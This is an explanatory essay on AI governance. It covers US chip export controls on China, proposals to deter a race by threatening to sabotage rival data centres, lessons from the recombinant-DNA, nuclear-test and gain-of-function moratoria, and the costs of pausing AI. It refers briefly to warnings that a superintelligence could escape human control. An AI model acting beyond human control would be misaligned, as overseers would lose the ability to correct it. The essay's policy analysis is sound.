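Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic is one of the strongest supporters of this policy. Its national security policy chief, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate hearing that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies mainly need to avoid squandering their lead in computing power.

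Bessent says Nvidia's H200, a step below its best chips, is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. They have ordered few, and he thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, where companies can rent computing power without importing chips.

Export controls slow only one side. They lengthen the American lead, which gives American developers more time that they could spend on safety, but don't require them to use it that way. Trump gave the standard objection on 20 November, when he said that if America won't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves."

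If export controls lead China to make enough of its own chips, a slowdown would be harder to verify and Nvidia would lose sales. Other governments can count China's chips as they leave the factory only while China has to buy them abroad. The controls also help persuade Beijing that talk of safety is a cover for holding China back.

But the controls also give Washington something to trade. It could offer China better chips on condition that they go into registered data centres and that both countries accept the same inspections and limits on training. Neither government appears to have proposed this, and many people in Washington would consider it a surrender.

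### Threatening to sabotage data centres

Some writers hope to prevent a race through threats instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that states would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and end with bombing the data centres.

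Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing which projects would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. One clear attraction of the idea is that it doesn't depend on either side keeping its word.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence depends on knowing what the other side is doing. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Suppose 5% of a rival's large data centres are running a forbidden project, and spies flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 data centres, they would flag 45 that are running the project and 95 that are harmless, so about two in three attacks would hit the wrong target.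 These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare threat.

An attack on a nuclear power's territory could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to spread out its data centres and build them underground, which would make them harder to inspect. The threat of sabotage would probably work better as a penalty for breaking a treaty, because inspectors would then supply some of the evidence and both sides would have agreed on what counts as a violation.

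### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have stopped promising or powerful research before. Three cases come up often in debates about AI.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that the experiments could create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. No law required researchers to comply, but they apparently did. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines the following year.

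The moratorium worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, their scientists mostly knew one another, and nobody was yet making money from the results. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from starting a huge secret programme around the same time to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, which had no inspectors to enforce it.

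Nuclear powers found it much easier to stop tests that others could detect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where fallout or other signals would reveal a violation. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

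The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't stop countries from designing better bombs. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. France and China never signed. A ban on all nuclear tests followed in 1996 and has never entered into force, yet from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

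After the 1963 treaty, the signatories moved their nuclear tests underground, and an AI agreement could easily have a similar effect. If governments banned large training runs because they are easy to see, developers would put more effort into algorithms, which are harder to monitor.

The American pause on gain-of-function research was narrower. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause did not apply to privately funded work or to other countries. The government could easily check compliance because it funded the affected experiments. The National Institutes of Health halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review risky proposals one by one.

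| Precedent | Who agreed | What others could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Scientists, voluntarily | Very little, though the few laboratories knew one another | Safety rules replaced it after about seven months |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, without a treaty | Atmospheric tests, but not all underground ones | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
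| Partial test ban, 1963 | The same three countries, later joined by most others but not by France or China | Tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | Still in force, though testing moved underground |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | The US government, for research it funded | Grants | Case-by-case review replaced it |

None of these precedents is a good match for a pause on frontier AI. Berg's moratorium needed no enforcement because so few people wanted to break it, and the gain-of-function pause covered only one funder. The test bans are the closest match, since they restrained bitter rivals. But those rivals already had working bombs when they agreed to test them only underground, and the agreement let them keep those bombs.

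### Whether AI is too valuable to slow

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, makes the best-known case that people regularly slow down technologies. It lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. For example, American rules obstructed human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about 25 years, although these bacteria kill roughly half a million people a year. Often regulators, ethics committees, public disapproval and lawsuits were enough to slow a technology without a treaty.

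China has restrained its own scientists too. The researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The possibility that America would produce edited babies first did not lead Beijing to permit them.

The usual reply is that AI has much greater commercial and military value than anything on Grace's list, and this is mostly right. No company ever raised $81 billion to develop human cloning, and militaries lose nothing by giving up geoengineering. Nuclear power is the best counterexample. Many countries slowed it even though it was clearly valuable, but they could burn coal and gas instead.

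Grace answers that a technology's value depends on what it will do. A weapon that is likely to harm its owner isn't worth much, so a government that believed the warnings about loss of control would see little military value in an uncontrolled superintelligence. This is a good argument if officials come to believe those warnings. At present they can see the profits and the models' hacking skills much more clearly than the danger, and an ordinary model that hacks well and obeys orders is useful to an army. The precedents therefore suggest that a slowdown is possible but would have to start from a fear both governments share.

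### What a pause would cost

Delay costs lives if AI would have saved them. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a pause of one year would cost 600,000 lives. It would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by at least

600,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.007 percentage points

to save as many living people as it lost. That is a tiny reduction next to the risks that Christiano or Hubinger describe. If AI could prevent a third of all deaths, the break-even point would rise to about 0.24 points, which is still small. But a year's pause doesn't automatically reduce the risk at all. It has to produce safety work, or an agreement, that makes a difference.

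In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for much less delay. Everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If it could extend lives enormously, people who already exist might be better off accepting even a high risk of catastrophe. He still sees a case for a short pause between developing a very capable system and fully deploying it. His conclusion depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live, and on leaving out the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

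A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause and the world's stock doubled every year, it would be four times as large by the end. If research on algorithms also continued, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every eight months, that requirement would fall to an eighth. The first training run after the pause could then be effectively 32 times as large as the last one before it, and developers would have no experience with runs of intermediate size.

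This probably overstates the jump, because companies that couldn't train larger models would buy fewer chips. Governments could also raise the limit in small steps instead of lifting it all at once. But while the limit was in place, safety researchers couldn't study some of the behaviour that worries them, because it appears only in more capable models.

The most serious problem arises if only some developers obey. If an American industry with a seven-month lead paused alone for a year, it could end up five months behind developers who had refused to stop.
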